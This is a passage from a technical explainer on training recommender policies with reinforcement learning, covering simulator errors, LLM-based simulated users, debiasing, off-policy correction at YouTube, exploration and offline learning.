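They also suggest that Q-learning is more easily misled than SARSA, because it uses the wrong choice rule to pick slates during training. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is thin. The simple versions of the two methods had the same return, 168.4, under the old rule. Under the new rule, SARSA scored 166.8 and Q-learning 166.5, a difference much smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

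A simulator may also leave out important user behavior. In the SlateQ simulator, users never get bored. The cyclist could watch 30 repair videos in a row and would probably become more interested in repairs, so a policy might learn to fill every slate with one good topic. According to *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the recommendations in Virtual-Taobao have no effect on the user's next round. A policy trained there can't learn that a bad page today may keep someone away tomorrow.

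User models that learn from logs can also copy the logs' biases. Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems*, note that earlier recommenders influenced the data and that popular and well-liked items are over-represented in it. The resulting error could be large. In KuaiRand, people watched 34% of a video on average when the recommender had picked it, but only 13% when it appeared at random. A user model trained only on recommended videos would greatly overestimate how much of a random video people watch, and a policy trained with that model would be penalized too little for poorly matched recommendations. Shi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by collecting their data with a random engine, but few platforms would want to collect 400 million records that way.

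### How optimisation finds the errors

An average error in a simulator can be small and still do a lot of damage, because training searches for policies that score well and some policies score well by mistake. Let J(π) be the true value of policy π, and let the simulator's estimate be

J_sim(π) = J(π) + ε(π)

where ε is the error. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good and their errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the highest estimate is simply the one with the luckiest error. On average it looks about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. With only 10 policies, the figure is about 1.5.

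Simulating more users averages out random variation in how individual users behave, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the user model, which is the same in every run.

In practice, some policies are better than others. If their true values vary as much as the estimation errors do, on average half of the winner's apparent lead is real. The engineer should expect the gain to halve on the live platform, but has still picked a good policy.

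The problem gets worse when the simulator's errors are larger for some policies than for others. In an invented example, 500 familiar policies have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 500 unusual ones have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The true value of every unusual policy is 1 lower than that of the familiar ones. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.6 among the familiar policies and about 2.0 among the unusual ones, so picking the policy with the highest estimate will almost always select one that is worse than every familiar policy.

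Real simulators seem to have larger errors for unusual policies. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (2019) tested batches of 20 policies both in a simulator and on real users. The results were correlated, but the simulator was too biased to replace live tests, and its errors grew as outcomes moved further from those of the existing system. The bias also depended on which settings an experiment tuned, so a correction learned in one experiment would not carry over to the next.

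Shi and colleagues ran into the same problem. Virtual-Taobao was most accurate for policies close to the historical one, but those offered little improvement. A powerful learning algorithm could easily find a policy that did well in the simulator and poorly on the real site. One possible remedy is to penalise unusually large actions during training. When they did this, the resulting policy sold more on the real site than one trained without the penalty, as we would expect if the unpenalised policy had been exploiting the simulator's errors.

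### Language models as users

A language model can also simulate a user. An engineer gives it a description of a person, some viewing history and the current page, and it predicts what that person would do next. The model has already learned something about what a wheel-truing video is and who might watch it, so it can simulate responses to new items without any record of how people reacted to them. It can also generate written reasons for rejecting an item.

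According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), simulated users based on language models tend to accept most film suggestions whatever their stated tastes, while real people reject nearly half. A recommender trained on these simulated users would receive little penalty for a bad suggestion.

Descriptions can also have effects the engineer didn't intend. A simulated person's profile often includes both their tastes and their activity level, which is supposed to affect only how long they browse. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that activity level also changed what the simulated users seemed to like, which distorted measurements of their satisfaction.

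Choosing a different language model can matter as much as training the recommender. In *SimRec*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small shopping assistant with another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, playing the customer. They gave the simulated customer a set of needs but not the correct product, so it couldn't reveal the answer. When the assistant suggested something unsuitable, the customer explained what was wrong with it. Training raised the share of requests that ended with a correct recommendation from 21.2% to 24.1%.

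Zhang and colleagues then put other models in the customer's place and kept everything else the same:

| Model playing the customer | Correct final recommendation |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 24.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.4% |

The three scores span 4 percentage points, more than the 2.9 points gained from training. There were 901 test requests, so a point is about nine requests and the exact order is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' description doesn't make clear whether they retrained the assistant for each customer or only changed the customer during the test. If they only changed the test, the result shows how much the score depends on which model plays the customer, but not much about what the assistant would have learned from each one. Without a trial on real shoppers, we also can't tell which score is closest to how the assistant would perform with them. The score may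 have been highest with GLM-5.1 because it gave more helpful feedback than a real customer would.

### How closely simulated users match real people

A simulator used to train a new recommender needs *counterfactual robustness*, the ability to predict how people will respond to policies that did not produce its training data. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that a Google team designed to test for this. It contains 4,146 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. About a fifth of the tasks went to a deliberately bad assistant that misread requests, strayed off topic and searched with incomplete product information. Participants' satisfaction score was 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one, and their frustration score rose from 0.06 to 0.16.

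A realistic simulated shopper should also show more frustration with the bad assistant, even if it has never encountered one like it. Meshi and colleagues tested three simulated shoppers based on Google's Gemini models. One had only written instructions, one also saw similar human conversations as examples, and the third was trained further on human conversations. All three were noticeably unlike people, but the two that used human data adapted more realistically to an unfamiliar assistant than the one with only instructions. This suggests that they had learned something about how people react and weren't just copying their style. The test covered only what shoppers wrote, though, and a video recommender depends mainly on clicks and watch time.

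Simulated users can match the average click rate of real users much more easily than they can show which recommender is better. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 500 people and 500 simulated users the same interface and recommender. The people had a click rate of 0.300 and the simulated users 0.296. But a program that clicked at random 30% of the time would also match the human rate, and it would click just as often with a bad recommender as with a good one.

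In a separate, more demanding test with MovieLens data, Zhang and colleagues compared how often real and simulated users chose each item. The correlation was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match, though this was still the highest among the five simulators they tried. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison with real people doesn't show whether the simulator could rank different recommenders correctly in a live experiment.

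Other tests check whether simulated users match the tastes of individual people. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to simulate users, using records of human sessions. They then showed each of 1,000 simulated users 20 items and asked which ones its human counterpart had interacted with. On MovieLens, when half the items were ones the person had interacted with, the answers were right 82% of the time. This test does not measure how well the simulated users predict people's responses to a new recommender.

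Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *UserArena*, tested simulators against the result of a live experiment. They started with 64,729 shopping sessions by 11,010 people on a large Asian shopping platform and rebuilt the pages so that simulated shoppers could scroll, click and buy. The platform had already compared two recommendation policies in an A/B test. Zhao and colleagues ran the same two policies on simulated shoppers and checked how closely the difference between them matched the real one. If one policy had beaten the other by 10% with real customers but only 1% in a simulator, an engineer relying on that simulator might have concluded that the two were practically the same.

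The closest match came from a training method that Zhao and colleagues developed. A teacher model receives a summary of what the shopper wanted, drawn from the whole session, and guides a student model that receives only the current page and what came before. The student trains on its own responses as well as recorded ones, so its training includes some practice at continuing from its own mistakes. The close match is encouraging, but there was only one A/B test to compare with, so the simulator could have come close by luck and still be badly wrong about the next pair of policies.

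## Training policies that tolerate errors in the simulator

Every simulator is wrong about some users, and training tends to find policies that exploit its mistakes. A team can clean the data the user model learns from, train on many simulators at once, lower the reward where predictions are unreliable, build on a ranker that already works, or combine these remedies.

### Removing logging bias first

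The simplest remedy changes only how the user model learns. *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2020) uses artificial ratings to show the problem. Only 8.8% of all the ratings were 4 or 5 stars, but users had a 58% chance of logging a 5-star rating and a 3% chance of logging a 1-star one. As a result, about half of the logged ratings were 4 or 5 stars. A user model fitted to that log would predict far too many clicks.

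Their correction has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability that the log contains each user's rating of each item.
2. Fit a model that predicts ratings, dividing the error on each logged rating by this probability. In the artificial data, a 1-star rating then counts about 20 times as much as a 5-star one.
3. Use the model to fill in the missing ratings.
4. Simulate a click when the predicted rating is above 3 and a skip otherwise, and train the policy on these responses.

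This is importance weighting with a target distribution in which every user-item pair is equally likely. It assumes that the estimated probabilities are accurate and that no true probability is zero.

To test the correction, Huang and colleagues trained one policy in a debiased simulator and another in an ordinary simulator built from the same log. They then built a third simulator from ratings of randomly chosen items and counted the clicks each policy received in it over 10 turns. They used two datasets, one from Yahoo with 10 random ratings from each of 5,400 users, and one about coats with 16 from each of 290 users. Most user-item pairs still had no rating, so they ran one version of the test in which the policies could recommend only items the user had rated, and another in which a model predicted the missing ratings.

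Weighting reduced the mean squared error of the predicted ratings from 2.26 to 1.52 on the Yahoo data and from 1.22 to 1.13 on the coat data. The policy trained in the ordinary simulator received more clicks during training than the debiased policy, but in the third simulator the debiased policy did better in three of the four tests, with no clear difference in the other. The higher score during training was therefore a result of the bias. No real users took part, and all the simulators used the same rule for clicks, so the tests couldn't reveal a mistake in that rule.

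Huang and colleagues also varied the amount of bias in their artificial log. When the bias was low, the debiased policy did worse over 10 turns than the ordinary one, probably because the noise the weights added hurt performance more than removing the bias helped.

Weighting can fail much more badly than that. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested it with simulated viewers based on KuaiRec's nearly complete table and KuaiRand's random insertions. Weighting raised the total reward per session from 12.0 to 12.8 on KuaiRec but cut it from 10.9 to 3.6 on KuaiRand. The paper attributes the drop to the high variance of the weights. A team could check for this problem before training by calculating the effective sample size.

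### Training on many simulators

Even after debiasing, the team has only one user model, and the policy can exploit its remaining errors. If the policy trains in many different simulators, a strategy that works in only one of them earns little reward.

The policy can also use early responses to infer which kind of user it is serving. Suppose the cyclist gets bored after three repair videos in one simulator but never gets bored in another. The policy can change the subject when the cyclist skips the fourth video, whereas it would have to compromise between the two simulators if it ignored the responses.

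Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Sim2Rec*, developed a method of this kind and tested it at the ride-hailing company DiDi. Each day, DiDi recommends a programme to each driver, with a task to complete and a bonus for completing it. The training works as follows:

1. Fit a set of simulators to the logs, using different random seeds and data from different cities. Chen and colleagues fitted 15.
2. Pick a simulator and a city at random, start from a logged state and run the policy for up to five simulated days.
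3. After each day, update a short list of numbers, z, that summarises how the driver seems to behave. A neural network with a running memory calculates z from the driver's responses and from a summary of all the drivers in the city.
4. Choose the next programme using the driver's current state and z.
5. Adjust the policy and the network together to increase the total reward, then repeat with another simulator.

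After launch, the network keeps updating z as real drivers respond, so the policy can adapt without further training.

Chen and colleagues first trained on 12 of the simulators and tested on the other three. Sim2Rec scored 0.470, 0.483 and 0.479, while an ordinary simulator-trained policy scored 0.450, 0.241 and 0.027. In a seven-day live experiment that followed, Sim2Rec improved the average daily reward by 6.9%, compared with 0.1% for a policy that trained on the same simulators but did not infer z. This is good evidence that the inference helped, and that training on varied simulators was not enough on its own. But the policy only had to set the terms of a driver's programme, a much smaller choice than picking from millions of videos.

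### When every simulator is wrong

This approach needs at least one simulator that resembles the real users. If real viewers leave after two dull videos but every simulated viewer stays for 20, the policy won't have learned to keep an impatient viewer. The network will give the real viewer a value of z that it learned for simulated viewers who behave differently, and more responses won't fix that.

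Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulators. For some groups of drivers, a smaller bonus implausibly led to more completed orders. The simulators often produced the same implausible responses, and 15% of drivers fell into one such group in all of them. A policy trained without safeguards against this appeared to raise orders by 8.1% and cut costs by 10.0%, even in a simulator kept out of training. Testing in that simulator did not reveal the error because it had learned the same implausible responses.

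They removed drivers who, in the simulator, worked less when offered a bigger bonus, and they blocked bonuses outside the range each driver had recently received. With all the safeguards in place, the apparent gain in orders fell to 2.0%. Video platforms would find such checks harder to design, because few rules about viewers are as dependable as the rule that people work more for a bigger bonus.

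In their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested six shopping simulators against a live experiment. The best reproduced 71% of the real difference in click rates between two policies, and the other five reproduced between 0.4% and 30%. A team using only those five would have had a varied set, but every simulator in it would have greatly understated the difference.

### Correcting the simulator with a small real sample

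A team that can collect some real sessions can use them to find where the simulator is wrong. *Sim-to-Real Interactive Recommendation via Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) adapts a method from robotics that changes the reward instead of the simulator.

They train two classifiers to tell real interactions from simulated ones. One sees the user's state s and the recommended item a, while the other also sees the next state s′. If the next state makes an interaction easier to identify, real and simulated users must respond differently. Subtracting the first classifier's log odds from the second's gives an estimate of

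Δr = log p_real(s′ | s, a) − log p_sim(s′ | s, a)

The policy then trains on the simulator's reward plus a constant times Δr.

Suppose the simulated cyclist finishes a tenth repair video 80% of the time, but similar real viewers finish it 40% of the time. Δr is log(0.4/0.8) = −0.69 when the simulated cyclist finishes, and log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 otherwise. On average, recommending the video in the simulator lowers the policy's reward by 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 1.10, or about 0.33, so the policy will tend to recommend something else.

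The average correction is negative whenever the real and simulated probabilities differ, so it also discourages the policy from showing videos that real viewers like more than the simulator predicts. The correction can't add behaviour that the simulator lacks. If simulated viewers never leave out of boredom, no change to the reward will let the policy practise with viewers who do.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on film and anime ratings, treating one genre as the simulator and another as the real world, with training data from 200 "real" users. Correcting the reward raised the score by 4% to 16% on three pairs of film genres and by 2% to 12% on three pairs of anime categories. These experiments are useful tests of adapting to different items, but the "real" users were also reconstructed from ratings, so the results don't show that the method works on a live platform.

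### Penalising disagreement

A team without a real sample can still look for predictions that seem unreliable. It trains several user models with different starting points or different parts of the log, then compares their predictions for each recommendation. Where the models disagree, it lowers the reward:

penalised reward = r − λ × disagreement

Here r is the average prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three models predict what share of each video the cyclist will watch, and we measure disagreement by the standard deviation:

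| Video | Predictions | Average | Disagreement | Reward with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a worn chain | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Restoring an antique tandem | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Without a penalty, the policy chooses the tandem. It switches to the chain when λ is about 0.44 and still chooses the chain at λ = 1.

The penalty comes with a guarantee if it is large enough. Let U(π) be the average disagreement about the recommendations that policy π makes in the simulator, and suppose λU(π) is at least as large as the simulator's error for every policy. Training picks the policy π̂ with the highest penalised value. If π* is the policy that is truly best, then

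J(π̂) ≥ J_sim(π̂) − λU(π̂) ≥ J_sim(π*) − λU(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2λU(π*)

The first and last steps follow from the error bound, and the middle step holds because π̂ scored at least as well as π* in training. The chosen policy can therefore be much worse than the best policy only if the models' predictions for the best policy differ widely.

The weak point is the assumption that simulators will disagree where they are wrong. DiDi's simulators made some of the same mistakes, so a penalty based on disagreement would have missed them. *ROLeR* (2024) makes a similar objection and instead bases its penalty on how far a user is from their nearest neighbours in the data. That measure doesn't depend on several models making different mistakes, but a user with many close neighbours may still respond unexpectedly to a new kind of video.

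The penalty also makes the policy avoid good videos that the old system rarely showed. If the cyclist would watch 90% of the tandem video, the policy has missed the better choice. It won't collect the responses that could settle the disagreement either, so the next version may make the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues measured this drawback on KuaiRec. Their penalty was the highest variance that any of the user models predicted, a quantity closely related to disagreement. A simulated session lasted at most 30 videos and ended early if the policy repeated a category too soon. The reward for each video was the share of it that the user watched.

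| Training reward | Reward per video | Videos per session | Total reward | Share from dominant categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.77 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 36% |
| Uncertainty penalty | 0.89 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 48% |
| Uncertainty penalty and variety term | 0.77 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 38% |

With the uncertainty penalty, the policy picked videos that people watched for longer, but it relied more on the dominant categories and sessions ended sooner. Total reward fell, but by less than the scores normally vary. The variety term had a much clearer effect. It lowers the reward when the policy leads a user into a situation for which the log contains only a few different recommendations.

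Much of that gain depends on the rule for ending sessions. When Gao and colleagues made users more tolerant of repetition, other methods could beat theirs. They have some evidence that real people dislike repetition. In a larger KuaiRand log, people who saw more repeated categories were generally less likely to return the next day, even among those who watched a similar number of videos. That is a correlation, and it doesn't show whether the simulated users' limit was realistic.

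ByteDance uses a much weaker penalty in production. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system that arranges products, short videos, livestreams and adverts for shoppers. The training reward is the average of three models' scores for each slate, minus 0.01 times the standard deviation of those scores. In the tandem example, the penalty would be only 0.002 and wouldn't change the choice. The system raised sales value per user by 2.63% in a live experiment, but it replaced several components at once, so we can't tell whether the penalty helped.

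### Starting from the production model

A large platform already has a model that predicts how people will respond to its recommendations. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pinterest used such a model as both the simulator and the starting point for a new policy. The model had learned from 700 million video sessions to predict whether someone would watch a video, watch at least 10 seconds, save it, hide it or leave.

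Training starts from a logged user state. The policy picks a video, the production model predicts the user's response, and the simulator adds both to the user's history. These steps repeat until the model predicts that the user will leave. The reward for each video is the predicted probability that the user saves it, and the policy learns to estimate the total reward from the current video and later ones. This total discounts later rewards, so a reward four videos ahead counts for about a third of its full value.

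The policy begins as a copy of the production network, with an extra layer that passes on only the save prediction, so before further training it ranks videos solely by that prediction. It explores mainly among the top quarter of candidates because random choices from 100 million videos would rarely earn much reward. In a smaller test, a policy that started from random values hadn't reached the copied policy's initial performance after 500,000 training steps.

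Ben Ayed and colleagues then compared the trained policy with ranking by the save score alone, first in the simulator and then in a live experiment on 40 million users:

| Change in | Simulator | Live experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |

The number of sessions with at least 10 interactions also rose by 4.71%. This is strong evidence that a simulator-trained policy can work on a large video service. The simulator predicted the direction of all three changes in the table, but not their sizes. The gain in saves, which the policy was trained to increase, was about a quarter smaller with real users than in the simulator.

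The watching figures are harder to interpret because the baseline ranks videos only by saves, so it may pass over videos that people would happily watch but not keep. A simpler ranker that gave weight to watching, without planning ahead, might have achieved some of the gain.

The method assumes that the production model remains accurate as the policy moves away from the recommendations in the model's training data. If the model underrates tandem videos, the policy starts with that mistake and gets little reward for correcting it. Simulated histories also leave out unlikely actions, because an action enters the history only if its predicted probability passes a threshold, such as 50%. If the model correctly gives every video a 10% chance of a save, simulated users never save anything, while real users would save about one video in ten.

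### Choosing a remedy

Debiasing is worth trying first if the platform recorded its recommendation probabilities or inserted some videos at random. The team can hold out part of the random data to check whether weighting improves predictions. If a few rows dominate the weighted log, the team should cap the weights or not use them.

A platform that has a good ranker and can run a small live trial should probably start with the Pinterest approach. Its first policy behaves in a familiar way, and it has the best published live result of these methods on video. Training on many simulators makes more sense when users differ in ways their profiles don't reveal and stay long enough for the policy to learn those differences. DiDi could learn from drivers over many days, but someone who opens an app for three clips gives the policy very little data.

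The strength of the disagreement penalty, λ, should depend on how much harm a bad recommendation can do. In a feed of short clips, a viewer may just swipe past a poor choice, so the team can use a small λ and deliberately show some of the videos its models disagree about. On a service for young children, a larger λ would be sensible, even if it makes the recommendations less varied.

A team that can't run live trials can test a policy in simulators kept out of training, but those simulators may all share the same mistake. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a research roadmap for recommenders that act as agents, still lists overfitting to a simulator's quirks as an open problem. Until the team can test on real users, it's safer to keep the policy's choices close to the old recommender's.

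## Learning from the logs of an earlier recommender

A platform with billions of logged recommendations can train a new policy directly on the logs instead of in a simulator. The logs record real people's responses, but only to videos the old recommender showed them. Unless training corrects for this, the new policy tends to copy the old one, including its mistakes.

### Why the new policy copies the old one

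Chen and colleagues at YouTube, who had ruled out simulating realistic viewers, illustrated the problem with a ten-item example. Item i always earns a reward of i, so the best policy always recommends item 10 and earns 10. The logging policy favors items with lower rewards. It shows item i with probability (11 − i)/55, so item 1 fills about ten of every 55 rows in the log and item 10 fills one. This policy earns 4 on average.

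The team trained its policies with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes each recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If REINFORCE treats the log as though the new policy had produced it, training maximises

Σ_i β(i) × r(i) × log π(i)

where β(i) is the logging policy's probability of showing item i, r(i) is the reward and π(i) is the new policy's probability. The maximum comes when π(i) is proportional to β(i) × r(i), which works out here as i(11 − i)/220.

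| Item | Reward | Share of the log | Probability after uncorrected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| 6 | 6 | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% |

Training raises the average reward only from 4 to 5.5. Item 10 has ten times the reward of item 1 but appears in the log a tenth as often, so the new policy is equally likely to recommend either. It most often recommends items 5 and 6, which have mediocre rewards but are fairly common in the log.

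Retraining on the new policy's own log would help, because each round again multiplies each item's probability by its reward. But item 10 would not become the most likely recommendation until the seventh round.

### Correcting the gradient

The new policy's expected reward is J(π) = Σ_i π(i) r(i). Training should follow its gradient, ∇J, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises J fastest. Because ∇log π(i) equals ∇π(i)/π(i), we can write

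∇J = Σ_i r(i) × ∇π(i) = Σ_i π(i) × r(i) × ∇log π(i)

This is an average over recommendations made by π, but the log contains recommendations made by β. Multiplying and dividing each term by β(i) turns it into an average over the log:

∇J = Σ_i β(i) × [π(i)/β(i)] × r(i) × ∇log π(i)

The ratio π(i)/β(i) is an importance weight in which the two policies' probabilities replace q and p. Using it to learn from another policy's log is called *off-policy correction*.

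Suppose training starts with a policy that gives each of the ten items a 10% chance. A row showing item 10 then has a weight of 0.1/(1/55), or 5.5, while a row showing item 1 has a weight of 0.55. Each appearance of item 10 counts ten times as much as an appearance of item 1, which cancels out its rarity. The weights change as the policy does, and training ends with a policy that always recommends item 10.

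The same correction works for any logging policy that shows every item at least occasionally.

### What YouTube left out

On a real platform, one recommendation can affect what a viewer does for the rest of the visit. Chen and colleagues therefore credited each recommendation with R_t, the total reward from that point on, counting later rewards less and stopping after 4 to 10 hours. The exact weight for a recommendation a_t to a user in state s_t is now a product:

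w_t = [d_π(s_t)/d_β(s_t)] × [π(a_t | s_t)/β(a_t | s_t)] × Π_{t′>t} [π(a_t′ | s_t′)/β(a_t′ | s_t′)]

Here d_π and d_β measure how often users reach that state under the new and old policies. The middle ratio corrects for the current recommendation, and the final product corrects for all later ones.

Because the ratios multiply, a handful of visits would dominate the training. If a visit has ten more recommendations and the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of them, the product of the ratios is 1,024. If it is half as likely, the product is about 0.001.

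Chen and colleagues kept only the middle ratio, which makes the gradient much less noisy but slightly biased. R_t still depends on what the old system recommended later in the visit, so the policy learns which video is best to show now if the old system makes all later choices. This approximation is reasonable while the two policies are similar and gets worse as they diverge.

In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) at the Russian company VK keep a limited number of the later ratios, a compromise between keeping all of them and keeping none. They trained a music recommender on the public dataset Yambda-5B and found that using several ratios gave a higher expected reward than using one. Their results are estimates from logged data and a model of listeners' feedback, so they don't show whether real listeners would notice an improvement.

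### Estimating the logging policy

YouTube had no record of β. Many recommenders had contributed to the log, including some that the team didn't control. Some of the recommenders always made the same choice for a given user state.

Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which video the mixture of old recommenders would show in each state. Suppose half of the cyclist's recommendations came from a system that always chose the wheel video and half from a system that always chose the chain video. The model should then give each video a probability of 50%, even though neither system made random choices.

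The model and the new policy share one neural network that summarises the viewer's history, but only the policy's training can change that summary. The model learns from every recommendation in the log, while the policy learns only from those that earned a reward. The team also tried two separate networks, which took more computing power and gave no better results.

### Capping the weights

Mistakes in the estimate of β matter most for videos that the old system rarely showed. Suppose the new policy would show the cyclist a video about antique tandems 10% of the time, and the old system showed it 0.1% of the time, so the weight is 100. If the model estimates the old system's probability as 0.05%, the weight doubles to 200, and a single click on that video counts as much as 200 clicks with a weight of 1.

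The team limited the damage by capping the weight:

w = min(π/β, c)

They set the cap, c, to e³, or about 20. A lower cap makes training less sensitive to chance but also undercounts the rare videos that the correction is meant to help.

In the ten-item example, a cap of e³ lowers the average reward from 10 to 9.4. Training no longer settles on item 10 alone, and instead gives about 41% of the probability to item 10 and 59% to item 9. The loss is small compared with that from uncorrected training, which averages 5.5. The example has none of the random variation that makes a cap useful.

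Chen and colleagues also tried rescaling the weights by their total and penalising policies that moved far from the old one. Neither improved the live results further.

### Recommending more than one video

The corrected gradient finds the single best recommendation, but a candidate generator has to supply many. In another of the team's simulations, the system recommends two items from a set of ten. One item earns a reward of 10, another earns 9 and the other eight earn 1 each. The ordinary correction gives nearly all of the probability to the best item, so the policy barely distinguishes the second-best from the eight poor ones.

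The team's solution was to reward the policy for including a good item somewhere among its recommendations. If the system makes K independent draws and has a probability p of picking an item each time, the item appears at least once with probability

α = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Putting α in place of π in the corrected gradient multiplies each weight by the rate at which α rises with p:

dα/dp = K(1 − p)^(K−1)

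YouTube used K = 16, which gives these values:

| Probability per draw, p | Chance of appearing in 16 draws | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 13.8 |
| 5% | 56.0% | 7.4 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 0.08 |

When a good video is unlikely to appear, training raises its probability up to 16 times as fast as the ordinary correction would. This multiplier falls below 1 once the video's probability passes about 17%. At 30%, the video is already almost certain to appear, so training nearly stops raising its probability, which leaves room for other videos. In the simulation with two good items, the formula implies an ideal split of about 53% to 47%.

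This derivation assumes that a viewer engages with at most one of the recommended videos and that the value of each video doesn't depend on the others. Two nearly identical videos about truing a wheel would break the second assumption, because few people need both.

### Collecting data through exploration

The platform can't use weights to learn how people would respond to a video that the old system never showed. For that it needs *exploration*, which means deliberately showing some videos that the policy would not rank first.

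Picking videos at random from all of YouTube could show people inappropriate ones. Chen and colleagues instead sampled videos according to the policy's probabilities. Their system fetches a large set of the most likely videos, always recommends a few from the top, and fills the remaining places by drawing from the rest of the set. More likely videos are drawn more often, and a temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours them.

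In a live experiment, serving sampled recommendations instead of the top-ranked ones made no statistically significant difference to viewing time. This suggested that exploration did little harm to viewing time, but the experiment didn't measure the benefit of training on viewers' responses to the sampled recommendations. An ordinary live experiment would miss that benefit if both recommenders learned from the same log, because the exploration data would improve the control model too.

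The team therefore split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%, and trained two models, each on data from the large group and one of the small groups. The first model's small group received only top-ranked videos, while the second's received sampled recommendations. The second model raised viewing time by 0.07%, even though only one in 19 users in its training data had provided this exploration data. Chen and colleagues expected a larger gain once everyone received sampled recommendations.

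Exploration may also have benefits that take longer to appear. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) draws on experiments on a platform with billions of users to argue that a short-term loss of engagement can be worthwhile if exploration expands the set of content that the platform successfully recommends.

How much a recommender should explore depends on how its log will be used. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies logs that a company will use to estimate the value of new policies. Showing mostly high-reward items makes the estimates less noisy, but the log may then lack items that a new policy would choose.

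### What the corrections did on YouTube

Chen and colleagues tested each change in a live experiment:

| Change | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploration data | +0.07% | not reported |
| Adding off-policy correction | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adding the top-K version, with K = 16 | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Loosening the cap from e³ to e⁵ | −0.52% | not reported |

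The ordinary correction clearly made the policy copy the old model less. The share of the policy's nominations from outside the old model's top ranks almost tripled. It is less clear that viewers benefited. They watched more videos, which the team took as a sign that they were enjoying the recommendations more. But viewing time did not rise significantly, so they may just have spent less time on each video.

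The top-K version has stronger evidence. After it went into production, the team compared several values of K with 16. Viewing time fell by 0.66% with K = 1, which makes the method identical to the ordinary correction, and by 0.35% with K = 2. A value of 32 did about as well as 16, and in a later test, K = 8 gave a further gain of 0.15%.

The result for the cap shows that large weights can be harmful. With the cap at e⁵, one row can count almost 150 times. The team suggests that the policy may have learned too much from a few videos that happened to earn high rewards.

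These gains can't be added together, because each successful change went into production before the next experiment and altered both the baseline and the training data. They also don't show how reinforcement learning compares with supervised learning, since both the control and the treatment in each experiment used REINFORCE.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the cleanest public case of a formal reinforcement learning result in an already sophisticated production system. It also notes that the policy was one of several candidate generators, and a separate ranker scored their pooled candidates. The ranker could discard many of the unusual videos that the correction added, so the effect on viewers may have been much smaller than the change in the policy's nominations.

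### What YouTube uses now

YouTube has since replaced the 2019 model. By 2025 its best candidate generator in production was a Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, but it still relied on a huge table with a separate entry for each video. Ruining He and colleagues then added PLUM, which adapts one of Google's Gemini language models and identifies videos by codes computed from their content.

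PLUM learns to predict which videos people clicked, and a hand-designed reward determines how often each click appears in the training data. The loss function that He and colleagues published has no importance weight. It has the same basic form as the uncorrected objective in the ten-item example, so we might expect PLUM to copy the old system's preferences.

PLUM recommended a wider range of videos than the Transformer did. Among long videos, 95% of PLUM's impressions covered 2.6 times as many titles as 95% of the Transformer's. When He and colleagues added PLUM's candidates to the pool, views of long videos rose by 0.80% compared with giving the Transformer the same number of extra places. Learning from content may have helped PLUM recommend videos that the old system didn't favour. But the wider range doesn't show that the logging bias has gone, because PLUM could still underrate good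 videos that the earlier systems rarely showed.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube ranker that uses reinforcement learning on logged sessions to estimate the long-term value of its choices. Gemini models now propose changes to the ranker's reward, network and training method, and the most promising changes go into live experiments.

### Staying close to the logged choices

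The 2019 YouTube policy received new data within a day, so mistakes could show up in later logs and training could correct them. *Offline reinforcement learning*, by contrast, learns from a fixed log. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, note that recommender research often calls both situations "off-policy", which hides this difference.

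A fixed log is especially risky for Q-learning, one of the methods that the SlateQ team tried in its simulator. For each logged step, Q-learning sets a target for the value of the recommendation:

target = r + γ × max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the user's next state, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. The maximum covers every video the system could recommend next, including those with no data.

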